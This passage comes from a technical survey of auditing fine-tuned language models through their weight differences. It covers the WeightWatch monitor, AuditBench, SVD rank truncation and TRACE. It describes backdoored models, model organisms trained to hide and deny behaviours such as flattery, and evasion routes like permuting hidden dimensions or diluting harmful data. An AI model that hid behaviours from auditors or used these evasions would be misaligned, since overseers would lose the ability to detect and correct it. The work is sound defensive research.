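Suppose the similarities between tokens and one direction have ranged from −0.08 to 0.12 in ordinary conversations, and a new prompt has three tokens with similarities of 0.03, −0.02 and 0.31. The third exceeds the flagging threshold of 0.13, so the monitor flags the prompt. It then widens the range to 0.31, so an identical prompt sent a minute later would pass. Zhong and Raghunathan report detection rates for the first use of an input. An operator who wants to catch repeats has to keep flagged inputs from widening the range.

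Unlike this outline, the working version keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the assistant's, because the model reacts differently to the two, and leaves out the last three layers for numerical stability. In steering mode, once it removes a direction, it also removes that direction from every later token of the answer.

Jain and colleagues measured the input side of ΔW, whereas WeightWatch measures the output side. The residual stream after a layer contains contributions from the base weights and all earlier layers as well as from ΔW, so a high similarity with u doesn't prove that ΔW produced it. WeightWatch therefore has to use the range of similarities on ordinary text to identify unusual values.

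### The false-positive bound

Placing the limits at the most extreme values seen so far has a useful mathematical consequence. Take a single direction, and score each input by the highest similarity among its tokens. Suppose the monitor has processed n − 1 ordinary inputs and the nth comes from the same source. Each of the n inputs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/n. By the same reasoning, it falls below the old minimum with probability 1/n. One direction therefore raises a false alarm with probability at most 2/n. The probability that at least one of t directions does so can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so

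false-positive rate ≤ 2t/n

For the backdoor tests, Zhong and Raghunathan assembled 50,000 conversations, two thirds from WildChat (logs of real conversations with ChatGPT) and one third from UltraChat (a collection of instructional conversations). They used nine tenths of these to set the ranges and the rest to measure false positives. A 32-layer model without its last three layers has 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions. With 45,000 calibration samples, the bound on the false-positive rate is 2 × 1,160/45,000, or about 5%. The measured rates, averaged for each type of backdoor, were between 0.2% and 0.7%.

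A sum of this kind, known as a union bound, is loose when the same inputs trigger many directions. A prompt in a rare language might fall outside dozens of ranges at once, and the sum would count that one false positive dozens of times. The true rate would be 2/45,000, or 0.004%, if all 1,160 directions always triggered together, and 5.0%, almost as high as the bound, if they triggered independently. The measured rates lie between these two values, which suggests that false positives overlap heavily.

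The tolerance of 0.01 also lowers the rate. It is large enough to matter because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with a given vector. But using separate ranges for user and assistant tokens doubles the bound to about 10%, because each direction then has four limits instead of two.

An operator would need 464,000 conversations to guarantee a rate of 1% from this doubled bound alone, but far fewer are enough in practice. When Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated Llama 3.1 8B on a million conversations, the flag rate fell in proportion to 1/n, as the derivation predicts. They plotted it beside reference curves of 200/n and 500/n, which are well below the bound of 4,640/n for 1,160 directions with four limits each.

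The derivation assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. If users start sending much longer documents, each input has more tokens and so more chances to fall outside a range. On 1,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another set of chat logs, the false-positive rate for one backdoored model was 1.3%, compared with 0.78% on held-out conversations from the calibration source.

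### Detection of backdoors

The main test used versions of Llama 2 7B that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. Five LoRA models and five reinforcement-learning models came from earlier work by other groups. The reinforcement-learning models were trained with PPO on human feedback that an attacker had poisoned. Zhong and Raghunathan trained nine more models with full fine-tuning and saved each at five points during training. In the results below, a prompt counts as flagged if the monitor's alarm goes off before the model starts to answer, and a completion counts as flagged if the alarm has gone off by the end of the answer.

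| Training method | Trigger | Prompts flagged | Completions flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A statement that the year is 2024 | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | Discussion of OpenAI | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
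| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| PPO | One word or string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The weak result came from the LoRA backdoor with three alternative triggers, two of which were "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that these words were so common in the calibration set that they had already widened the normal range. They trained a replacement with three invented trigger words and report much better results. The share of prompts flagged rose from 27% to 53%, but the share of completions flagged rose only from 67% to 70%. Common trigger words therefore seem to explain only part of the weakness. The replacement was also trained on poor-quality data, which may have kept its rates down.

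In an earlier version of the work, Zhong and Raghunathan used the same training set for their fully fine-tuned models, which often produced incoherent text. On those models, WeightWatch flagged 99% of completions for one-word triggers, 56% for two words together and 73% for alternative words, with about 1% false positives. On prompts alone, the rates were 82%, 38% and 47%. Zhong and Raghunathan then retrained the models on 1,252 cleaner examples, which gave the much higher rates in the table. The new models are a fairer test of a competent attack, but the difference shows that detection depends on how the backdoor was trained. An attacker with messy data could unintentionally produce a model that is harder to monitor.

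Checkpoints saved during training show that WeightWatch responds to the trigger even before the backdoor works. The backdoors in the fully fine-tuned models became fully effective at about step 250, but by step 100 WeightWatch already flagged every triggered prompt in the six models with one- or two-word triggers. In the three models with alternative triggers, it flagged between 71% and 84% of triggered prompts by step 100 and all of them from step 300 onwards. The 93% in the table is an average that includes the early checkpoints, so the rate for the finished models is higher.

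### Comparison with other detectors

BEAT is a black-box method, so it needs only the model's outputs. Because a trigger works on any request, BEAT adds the suspect prompt to a harmful request. If the model then stops refusing, the prompt probably contains a trigger. In the five PPO models, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 2%, and between 2% and 98% at a rate of 10%. WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% in each model, with under 1% false positives.

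Part of this gap comes from the choice of ordinary text. BEAT's developers measured its false positives on 100 short UltraChat prompts, whereas WildChat includes jailbreaks and instructions such as a request to summarize the passage above. If BEAT attaches a summary request to a harmful text, the model writes a harmless summary instead of refusing, and BEAT raises an alarm. BEAT also starts with much less information and can be run on a model behind a commercial interface, where nobody outside the company could compute a weight difference.

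A comparison with equal access better shows the value of separate directions. Zhong and Raghunathan ran prompts through the base and fine-tuned models and flagged those with the largest total difference in activations. At a false positive rate of about 2% on ordinary text, this score caught 97% of triggered prompts in one PPO model but only 12% in another. It also flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger. PPO training had taught these models both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger, and both changes move activations away from the base. In three of the five models, harmful prompts without the trigger exceeded the threshold more often than those with it. Projections onto different singular vectors can separate these two causes, which the total difference combines.

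Another approach was to compare the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer. Answers to triggered prompts usually began with "Sure", like answers to harmless questions, while refusals began with "Sorry". By this measure the triggered prompts looked more normal than the harmful prompts the model refused.

### Detection of unlearned topics

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a subject. In the same kind of experiment, Zhong and Raghunathan treated questions about the forgotten subject as anomalies. They used a language model to filter conversations about the subject out of UltraChat, then set the normal ranges from the roughly 30,000 that remained.

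WeightWatch's detection rate varied widely between models. It flagged 91% of completions for a Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter, and 95% for a Llama 3 model trained with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the model's internal states when it processes harmful content. For Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36%. The false positive rate on the calibration source was between 0.7% and 1.8%.

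The filtering makes this test easier than monitoring real traffic, which includes questions about Harry Potter. If those questions had stayed in the calibration set, they would have widened the ranges, as common trigger words may have done for the weak LoRA result.

### Naming the directions in public models

An auditor with no particular anomaly in mind can use the same measurements by reading the conversations that set the limits of the range, rather than waiting for inputs that fall outside it. Zhong and Raghunathan first tried this on the unlearned models with ordinary traffic. For the Harry Potter model, 94 of the extreme conversations mentioned Harry Potter by name, compared with at most 4 for each of the five other models they searched. The counts are only roughly comparable because the calibration sets differed in size, but the difference is large.

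Zhong and Raghunathan then applied the method to the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, running all three on the same million conversations. For each direction, they listed the 30 conversations with the highest similarities on assistant tokens and the 30 with the lowest, and took 10 from each list. GPT-5.1 summarized each set of 10 in a label of at most ten English words. They read some of the labels, had a second language model pick out interesting ones, and counted how many directions had labels containing certain keywords.

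Limiting labels to ten words favours patterns that all ten conversations share, which filters out coincidences but also loses information. At one end of a Llama direction, two of the ten conversations, including the one furthest along the direction, were about Chinese political ideology, but the label mentioned only text that broke off mid-sentence. Many other labels describe the token at which the conversation was cut, such as a comma or half a word. Keyword counts add errors because they match the beginnings of words in the label regardless of what the words refer to, and "space", for example, can mean a blank character.

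Labels mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, 1 in OLMo and 2 in Llama, a difference large enough to be worth testing. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen had the most emoji labels and used emoji most often, but the label counts didn't predict the large gap between OLMo and Llama.

The labels for 18 directions in Llama, 11 in Qwen and 3 in OLMo mentioned steps. As a check, Zhong and Raghunathan gave each model 30 competition mathematics problems without asking it to reason step by step. The word "first" appeared in 77% of Qwen's answers, 70% of Llama's and 30% of OLMo's. Using the word is a crude sign of stepwise reasoning, but it separates OLMo from the other two. Both checks compare the chat models with one another and not with their base models, so they support the labels without proving that fine-tuning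 introduced the behaviours.

The evidence for other labels is weaker. Six Qwen directions had labels containing a word that begins with "politi", and no OLMo or Llama directions did. Zhong and Raghunathan connect this with earlier findings by others that Qwen agrees with the Chinese government on questions such as Taiwan. One of the labels describes Chinese political essays, but another mentions a single political incident among conversations about programming, and two others only describe some of the highlighted words as political. Directions related to Midjourney, an image generator whose users write elaborate prompts, appeared in all three models.

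OLMo allows a further check, because its developers published its fine-tuning data. Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model classify 3,000 sampled examples by topic:

| Topic | Share of supervised data | Share of DPO data | OLMo directions with a matching label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5.57% | 7.30% | 37 |
| Refusals | 1.13% | 0.47% | 16 |
| Mathematics | 7.74% | 4.84% | 15 |
| Midjourney | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
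| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
| Emoji | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |

Political content was more than ten times as common as Midjourney prompts, yet no direction had a political label. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the presence of data may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. For example, OLMo was fine-tuned on plenty of mathematics but solves only 8.5% of the school problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 80.6% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their explanation is reasonable, and it also fits the high count for refusals, since a base model only continues text and has to learn to refuse. The labelling could also explain the missing political label, because the summaries can drop a political theme, as they did for the Llama direction. Under either explanation, a missing label is weak evidence that a topic was absent from the training data.

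### Labelling directions without conversations

If a model has a built-in link between its internal directions and words, an auditor can label a weight difference without running inputs through the model. CLIP, a 2021 model, represents images and captions as vectors in one shared space, so an auditor can compare a direction on the image side directly with the vector for a phrase. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) used this shared space to study how fine-tuning changes CLIP's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block.

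For each head, they multiplied the two matrices that determine what it copies from one position to another, did the same for the fine-tuned version, and decomposed the difference between the two products. They passed each output direction through CLIP's final projection into the shared space. An algorithm then approximated the result as a weighted sum of up to five phrases from ConceptNet, a database of more than 1.3 million concepts. The algorithm starts with the closest phrase, then at each step adds one that matches the part still unexplained and is also close in meaning to the phrases already chosen. Without this preference for related phrases, the approximation is accurate but the phrases are often largely unrelated.

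Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder on photographs of flowers, pets or birds, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA. The phrases assigned to the strongest directions included "alpine flowers" and "oriental photinia" for flowers, "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau" for pets, and "black catbird" and "chiffchaff" for birds. GPT-5-mini judged most directions relevant to the training subject for all three datasets and both methods. Fine-tuning hardly changed the singular vectors of the full weight matrices, so decomposing only the fine-tuned weights would have mostly recovered concepts CLIP had learned before fine-tuning.

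The result supports the claim that singular vectors of a weight difference can have meanings people recognize, and the labels don't depend on which conversations are in a sample. But the judge knew which subject to look for, information that an auditor of an unknown fine-tune would lack. Flowers and dog breeds are also easy to name, unlike a habit such as flattering the user. The method still needs some data, because it centres the directions using the average vector of images from a large public collection.

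Language models don't have a separate caption space, but their output matrix links internal directions to vocabulary tokens. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) decomposed this matrix, rather than a weight difference, and listed the highest-scoring tokens for each direction. The groups of tokens were almost identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, while in Qwen2.5-1.5B words from several languages replaced some groups of brackets and punctuation. Miyashita also reports groups of objectionable words in both versions of Qwen, but withholds the words, so readers can't judge them. Subtracting one version's weights from the other's would largely cancel anything the two share.

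### Where the method stops working

WeightWatch needs the base model's weights. Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the PPO test using singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrices alone, with false-positive rates of about 10%. Detection stayed at 100% for two of the five models, but for another it fell to 7%, no better than flagging inputs at random. They suspect that noise left over from random initialization obscures the effect of fine-tuning in some models. All the base models they tested have seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024, so the results don't show how the method performs on much larger or newer ones.

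They also say that the method is not robust to an attacker who knows about it, who could, for example, reorder the model's hidden dimensions so that the two sets of weights no longer line up. The norm of the weight difference would then be suspiciously large, so an auditor could notice this trick. They don't claim that every evasion would leave such a sign. Removing these directions can also partly undo unlearning or safety training, so the method is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

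A monitor works best if the trigger never occurs in the calibration set, because each occurrence can widen the range that is supposed to exclude it. But an auditor who wants to discover the trigger needs it to occur there at least once, since the method can only point to conversations that somebody has run through the model. A million conversations without the trigger phrase would yield only harmless transcripts and labels, even if the backdoor direction were among the strongest in the weight difference.

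## Auditing a whole checkpoint from its weight difference

WeightWatch checks one input at a time, but anyone deciding whether to install or release a model needs to judge the model as a whole. Two methods from 2026 start this audit from the weight difference. In SVD rank truncation, the auditor keeps only the strongest direction of each ΔW and then questions the resulting model about itself. Without running the model, TRACE compares its weight difference with those of models whose training the auditor already knows, and gives a score for one kind of harmful training.

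### AuditBench

To test an auditing method, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such model organisms, made by adding LoRA adapters to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each one plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

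Half of the models learned their behaviour through transcript distillation, which is training on example chats. Each behaviour had 6,000 chats, half of which showed the behaviour without describing it. The other models learned theirs through synthetic document fine-tuning, on 40,000 documents that described the behaviour as something PRISM-4 had shown in fictional evaluations.

Many of the models admitted their behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. An automated red team extracted confessions, and a language model rewrote them to reveal nothing. The researchers trained one version of each model on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning, and another with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which also pushes the model away from the original confessions. The 14 behaviours, two ways to instil them and two ways to conceal them make 56 models. The concealment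 training updated a second adapter while the first stayed frozen, and each released model contains the sum of the two adapters.

The benchmark's investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with the target model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if a language model judges any of them correct. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which does not use the model's internals. With this tool, a helper model writes varied openings, and the target continues them as plain text rather than as an assistant. Averaged over all tools, success was 51.3% on document-trained models with supervised concealment training and 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO.

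### SVD rank truncation

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, introduced SVD rank truncation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the SVD of every ΔW and replace ΔW with its strongest piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.
2. Add these rank-one matrices to the base weights.
3. Ask the resulting model 15 general questions, for instance which unusual habit it suspects it has but would normally avoid mentioning.
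4. Give the answers to an investigator model, GPT-5 in the original tests, which makes ten guesses. AuditBench's rule for success applies.

The idea of truncating the weight differences came from their singular values. In a Qwen 3 14B version of one AuditBench model, most weight differences had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so their strongest direction held at least half of the squared norm. The method's developers guessed that this direction carried the hidden behaviour and that weaker directions carried the concealment. If so, truncation would leave a model that still has the behaviour but no longer hides it. Their example is the model that is too positive towards Anthropic researchers. With its full adapter, it answered a request for a confession with general remarks about hedging too much. After truncation, it said it might agree too readily with users who claim certain professional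 affiliations.

Over nine repetitions, the success rate was 85–98% on models trained on synthetic documents and 18–38% on models trained on transcripts. The plain-text tool had already reached 83–87% on the document-trained models without using any weights, though the comparison is uneven because the two audits used different investigator models and only one could ask follow-up questions. On transcript-trained models, truncation did about as well as an agent that only chats.

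The gap between the two groups may come from how well the models could describe their own behaviour before the concealment training. At that point, document-trained models confessed in 59% of tests and transcript-trained models in 10.5%. Truncation can at best undo the concealment, so it can't produce a description that the model could never have given. The results for individual behaviours fit this explanation. Deferring to users and seeking emotional attachment were easy to find, while behaviours limited to special tasks, such as hiding messages in synthetic training data, were hard to find.

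The other explanation is adapter geometry. Document-trained adapters have stable ranks closer to 1, so they may concentrate the behaviour more in a single direction, while transcript-trained adapters may mix behaviour and concealment across several. Both explanations could be true, but the self-knowledge explanation has better support because it rests on measured confession rates. Nobody has yet shown what the discarded directions do.

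The SVD does not always put behaviour and concealment in different components. Suppose the behaviour training adds 4u₁v₁ᵀ to a matrix and the concealment training adds u₂v₂ᵀ. If u₁ is perpendicular to u₂ and v₁ to v₂, the SVD recovers the two parts exactly, and truncating to the largest component removes the concealment. If the concealment training had made the larger change, truncation would instead keep the concealment and remove the behaviour. But if both parts respond to the same input direction v₁, their sum is (4u₁ + u₂)v₁ᵀ, which already has rank one, so truncation removes nothing.

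The separation remains unproved, although AuditBench makes it unusually easy to test. The two kinds of training produced two adapters, so a researcher with both could measure how much of each remains after truncation. Another control would be to scale the full ΔW down to the norm of its rank-one version. If the model also confessed with this smaller update, the explanation would be that concealment is fragile, and the choice of direction would matter less.

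### A model with 52 trained biases

AuditBench suits rank truncation because each model has exactly one hidden behaviour. Another test of the method used a model organism trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. One is a preference for numbers with a decimal place, even for counts such as 15.0 push-ups. This model's weight differences have much higher stable ranks than those in AuditBench. The investigator still had only ten guesses, so it could name at most ten of the 52 biases.

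| Directions kept per matrix | Biases identified | Answers mentioning reward models | Investigator suspected reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

Rank 1 revealed no biases, while ranks 2 and 3 each revealed three. This is consistent with the idea that several behaviours need several directions, though it is only one brief experiment on one model. It also means that finding nothing at rank 1 alone is weak evidence that a model has no hidden biases.

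Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested a different method on a copy of this model organism. They fine-tuned the base model many times to give it known behaviours, and trained a single LoRA adapter that makes all the resulting models describe their own behaviour. An auditor attaches the same adapter to an unknown fine-tune and asks it questions. Over 100 questions, this revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 for the unmodified model. The totals aren't comparable with those for rank truncation, which allowed only ten guesses. But none of the model's answers stated that it was trying to please a reward model, whereas the rank-3 answers did point to reward models.

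*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also describes adversarial decoding, which auditors can use when they can see token scores but not weights. It compares the scores that the fine-tuned model and a reference model give to each possible next token, and exaggerates the difference. Words that the fine-tuned model scores higher than the reference does, but would rarely produce, then appear in its output. The paper reports that this method matches rank truncation on AuditBench, and that it works without the base model if the reference is a model with a safety prompt.

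### How TRACE scores an update

Rank truncation relies on the model's self-reports. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present TRACE, which uses only the weights. TRACE has a narrower purpose, which is to test whether supervised fine-tuning trained the model to comply with harmful requests.

The auditor first fine-tunes the base model several times on each of three kinds of data: harmful requests with compliant answers (C), harmful requests with refusals (S), and ordinary chat, mathematics and code (B). The weight differences from each kind are averaged into a reference vector, written μ_C, μ_S or μ_B. The two harmless averages combine into μ_N = (μ_S + μ_B)/2. To compare two updates, TRACE multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products:

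K(i, j) = Σₘ ⟨ΔWᵢ,ₘ, ΔWⱼ,ₘ⟩

where m runs over the matrices in the audit, by default the query and value matrices of every layer. This is the ordinary inner product of two task vectors restricted to those matrices.

For an unknown update x, TRACE finds the non-negative coefficients γ_C and γ_N that make γ_Cμ_C + γ_Nμ_N as close as possible to x. The score is the harmful coefficient's share of the total:

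s_H = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

For example, suppose μ_C and μ_N each have an inner product of 4 with themselves and 2 with each other, and the unknown update has inner products of 5 with μ_C and 4 with μ_N. The best coefficients solve 4γ_C + 2γ_N = 5 and 2γ_C + 4γ_N = 4, so γ_C = 1 and γ_N = 0.5. The score s_H is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Doubling the size of the unknown update would double both coefficients and leave the score the same, so it measures the update's direction rather than the amount of training.

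On Qwen3-14B, the average score rose from 0.10 with no harmful training data to 0.85 with only harmful data. On Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.15 to 0.92. A score of 0.67 therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the training data were harmful. Each base model needs its own references, and an auditor who wants a yes-or-no answer also has to choose a threshold for each model.

### Does the score track harmful training?

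Bao and colleagues trained 190 LoRA models from each of four base models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo families. Each run used 100 examples, and the harmful share varied from 0% to 100%. The rank correlation between this share and s_H was between 0.986 and 0.992, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely. In larger runs with 10,000 varied examples, of which at most 10% were harmful, the correlation was 0.979 for Llama and 0.992 for Qwen.

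When harmful examples are added, the model both sees more harmful requests and learns to comply with them. To separate these effects, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same prompts in the same order, with the same random seed. One model in each pair learned to comply with the harmful prompts and the other learned to refuse. As the share of harmful prompts grew, the score rose for the complying models but stayed much lower and generally fell for the refusing ones, so exposure to harmful requests can't explain the result.

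In the control, every refusal came from a list of eight fixed texts, whereas the compliant answers varied from prompt to prompt. Part of the separation could therefore reflect training on stock phrases rather than training to refuse. Bao and colleagues did check that answer length doesn't explain the link between s_H and the harmful share, but varied refusals would make the control stronger.

s_H depends more on the proportion of harmful examples than on their number. When Bao and colleagues varied the size of the dataset, the proportion alone explained 92–97% of the variation in s_H, while the number alone explained 61–76%. An attacker can therefore lower the score by mixing the same harmful examples into a much larger dataset. With TRACE, the chance that a harmful model scored above a benign one was over 99% when 5% of the examples were harmful, but only 72% when 1% were.

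They also attacked 300 of their models with four automated jailbreak methods. The attacks succeeded more often on models with higher scores, with rank correlations from 0.72 for Mistral to 0.93 for Llama. Much of this correlation comes from the type and length of training. With both held constant, the correlation was 0.52 for Llama, about 0.3 for Qwen and OLMo, and −0.18 for Mistral. The score is better evidence of what a model was trained on than of how easily an attacker can misuse it.

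### Comparison with other detectors

Bao and colleagues compared TRACE with five other scores using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Score | What it uses | Same data source | Matched refusals | Other harmful dataset | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Inner products with reference updates | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
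| Update norm | Size of ΔW | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Spectral | Five statistics per matrix, in one layer | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| WeightWatch, adapted | Overlap of singular directions with references | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| PEFTGuard | Classifier trained on labelled adapters | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| CANARY | Activation differences on 30 prompts | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

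TRACE seems to do better on unfamiliar data than on its own source, probably because the tests on unfamiliar data left out the hardest cases, where the harmful share is below 5%. PEFTGuard's 0.15 is much worse than guessing, which means it usually ranked the refusing model as the more harmful of the two.

The low scores for WeightWatch, between 0.57 and 0.66, don't contradict the detection rates in its own tests, because Bao and colleagues tested a new score that they labelled an adaptation. Zhong and Raghunathan designed WeightWatch to flag unusual inputs, so it gives no score for a whole model. It also uses the attention-output and MLP down-projection matrices, which the adapters in this comparison left unchanged. The new score uses the query and value matrices instead. It takes up to 20 right singular vectors from each matrix and measures how much their span overlaps with the corresponding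 spans from the reference models.

This adaptation discards information that TRACE keeps. A subspace records neither the singular values nor the sign of the update, so ΔW and −ΔW give the same subspace. The right singular vectors also describe only the inputs an update responds to. Both models in a matched pair train on the same prompts, so these input directions are probably similar. Much of the difference between complying and refusing should then lie on the output side, which may be why the adapted score comes closest to chance on the matched pairs. The comparison shows that overlap between input directions is a poor way to classify these models, but it doesn't test WeightWatch as a monitor.

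### Backdoors need their own references

TRACE divides an unknown update between harmful and harmless references and ignores any part that neither explains. If an update has a negative inner product with both, both coefficients and the score are zero. An unfamiliar kind of harmful training can therefore look safer than ordinary fine-tuning.

Bao and colleagues found this with backdoors. They trained models to produce toxic text whenever a prompt contained the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". TRACE usually gave the backdoored models lower scores than clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.23. When a quarter or more of the training data was poisoned, the AUROC was 0, so every backdoored model scored below every clean one.

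Adding a fourth reference, the average of 24 updates with the same backdoor, and counting its coefficient as harmful raised the AUROC to 0.72. The AUROC was 0.99 for Qwen but 0.56 for OLMo. When averaging only eight updates, the overall AUROC was still only 0.35. The new reference also lowered the AUROC on ordinary harmful training, from 0.91 to 0.87 for the original data source and from 1.00 to 0.95 for new data. The references and test models in these tests used the same trigger and the same toxic dataset, so an unknown backdoor would probably be harder to find.

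Other detectors do much better on backdoors they were trained to recognize. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) compute five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the top direction's share of the summed singular values, the entropy of the singular values, and the kurtosis of the entries, which measures how heavy their tails are. A logistic regression trained on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each of three base models.

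The spectral score in the comparison table uses the same five statistics and reached only 0.63–0.68. These statistics may be better at detecting a simple backdoor, which links one trigger to one response, than broad training to comply. The perfect result also depended on favourable conditions. The training and test adapters contained the same two kinds of trigger, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed the attacker wouldn't try to evade the detector.

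Even the size of an update gives conflicting results. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple norm statistics perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters in one group of models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the norm was one of their weakest statistics, with an average AUROC of about 0.6. For Bao and colleagues' most heavily poisoned models, treating a larger norm as a sign of poisoning did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.13. The norm depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the data, so a threshold from one collection of adapters can fail on another.

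### Choosing a procedure

The choice depends first on whether the auditor can obtain reference models. TRACE came close to its full accuracy with four to eight reference runs per type of data, or 12 to 24 runs for each base model. That is practical for somebody who screens many fine-tunes of one popular model for harmful compliance, since each further audit takes only a few inner products. An introspection adapter needs far more fine-tunes (about 600 for the version that Shenoy and colleagues tested on AuditBench), but it gives a description in words and can report behaviours that its training didn't include. An investigator that used the adapter succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, about the same as the 58% with the plain-text tool, which needs no reference models.

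Rank truncation is easy to try without references on any model whose base weights are public. An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can also test how readily the model learns it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained only a random fraction of an adapter's parameters on 200 examples related to the suspected behaviour. When they trained 10–20% of the parameters, seven AuditBench models learned the related behaviour more readily than the ordinary Qwen3-14B did. This test needs a comparison model or behaviour, because a learning curve on its own has no obvious normal value. Kane and colleagues chose models that showed their hidden behaviour clearly, and they haven't compared the method with other audits in a realistic setting.

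If a fine-tune may contain several behaviours, it makes sense to run rank truncation at several ranks, using the stable ranks as a guide to which ones to try. TRACE can't list behaviours because it reduces the whole update to one number. Any behaviour without a reference can distort that number or leave it unchanged.

All the tests of rank truncation used LoRA, but in full fine-tuning the strongest direction can hold a much smaller share of the weight change. In Altaf's small Qwen model, keeping only that direction would discard nearly 96% of the squared norm and might remove the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

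When the reference models were trained with LoRA and the test models were fully fine-tuned, the correlation between TRACE's score and the harmful share was between 0.92 and 0.99, and the reverse combination did about as well. This held even though the harmful-versus-harmless directions from the two methods were almost perpendicular in three of the four base models, with cosine similarities of 0.003 to 0.006. A similarity of 0.006 is still far above chance, because the query and value matrices of the Llama model have about 670 million entries, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine of only about 0.00004. The score also depends on the ratio of the coefficients rather than on their size. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so an auditor of a model trained with reinforcement learning, or in several stages, would first have to check TRACE on models trained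 the same way.

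## Subtracting a task vector to remove a behaviour

An auditor who has found an unwanted behaviour can try to remove it by negation. They fine-tune a copy of the model to show more of the behaviour, then move the original model's weights in the opposite direction to the change that fine-tuning made. This requires one fine-tuning run, and the edited model has the same size and speed as the original.

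### Choosing how much to subtract

If θ stands for the base model's weights and τ for the copy's task vector, the edited model is

θ_new = θ − λτ

Here λ is positive. If a weight is 1.0 in the base model and 1.3 in the copy, τ is 0.3, and with λ = 0.5 the edited weight is 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. The subtraction has to start from the base model, because subtracting all of τ from the copy only restores the base model.

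Choosing λ requires held-out data for both the target behaviour and a control task that the edit should not affect. For image models, Ilharco and colleagues tried 21 values of λ from 0 to 1 and kept the largest one that preserved at least 95% of the base model's accuracy on the control task. For example, if the base model scores 80% on the control task, the edited model must score at least 76%. If λ = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give control scores of 78%, 76.5% and 71%, the rule selects 0.6, even though 0.8 might remove more of the behaviour. Because the rule takes the largest value allowed, a control loss of 3% or 4% in published results depends on the threshold as much as on the method.

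A Taylor expansion shows why a moderate λ can lower the target score more than the control score. For the loss L on any set of texts,

L(θ − λτ) ≈ L(θ) − λ τ·∇L(θ) + ½λ² τᵀHτ

where ∇L is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Fine-tuning moved the weights along τ because that lowered the loss on the target data, so τ·∇L is normally negative there, and subtracting τ raises the target loss roughly in proportion to λ. If the base model already does about as well as it can on the control text, the gradient there is close to zero and the damage grows with λ². Halving λ then halves the effect on the target but cuts the damage to a quarter. The approximation gets worse as λ grows, so it can't replace trying several values.

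### The 2022 experiments

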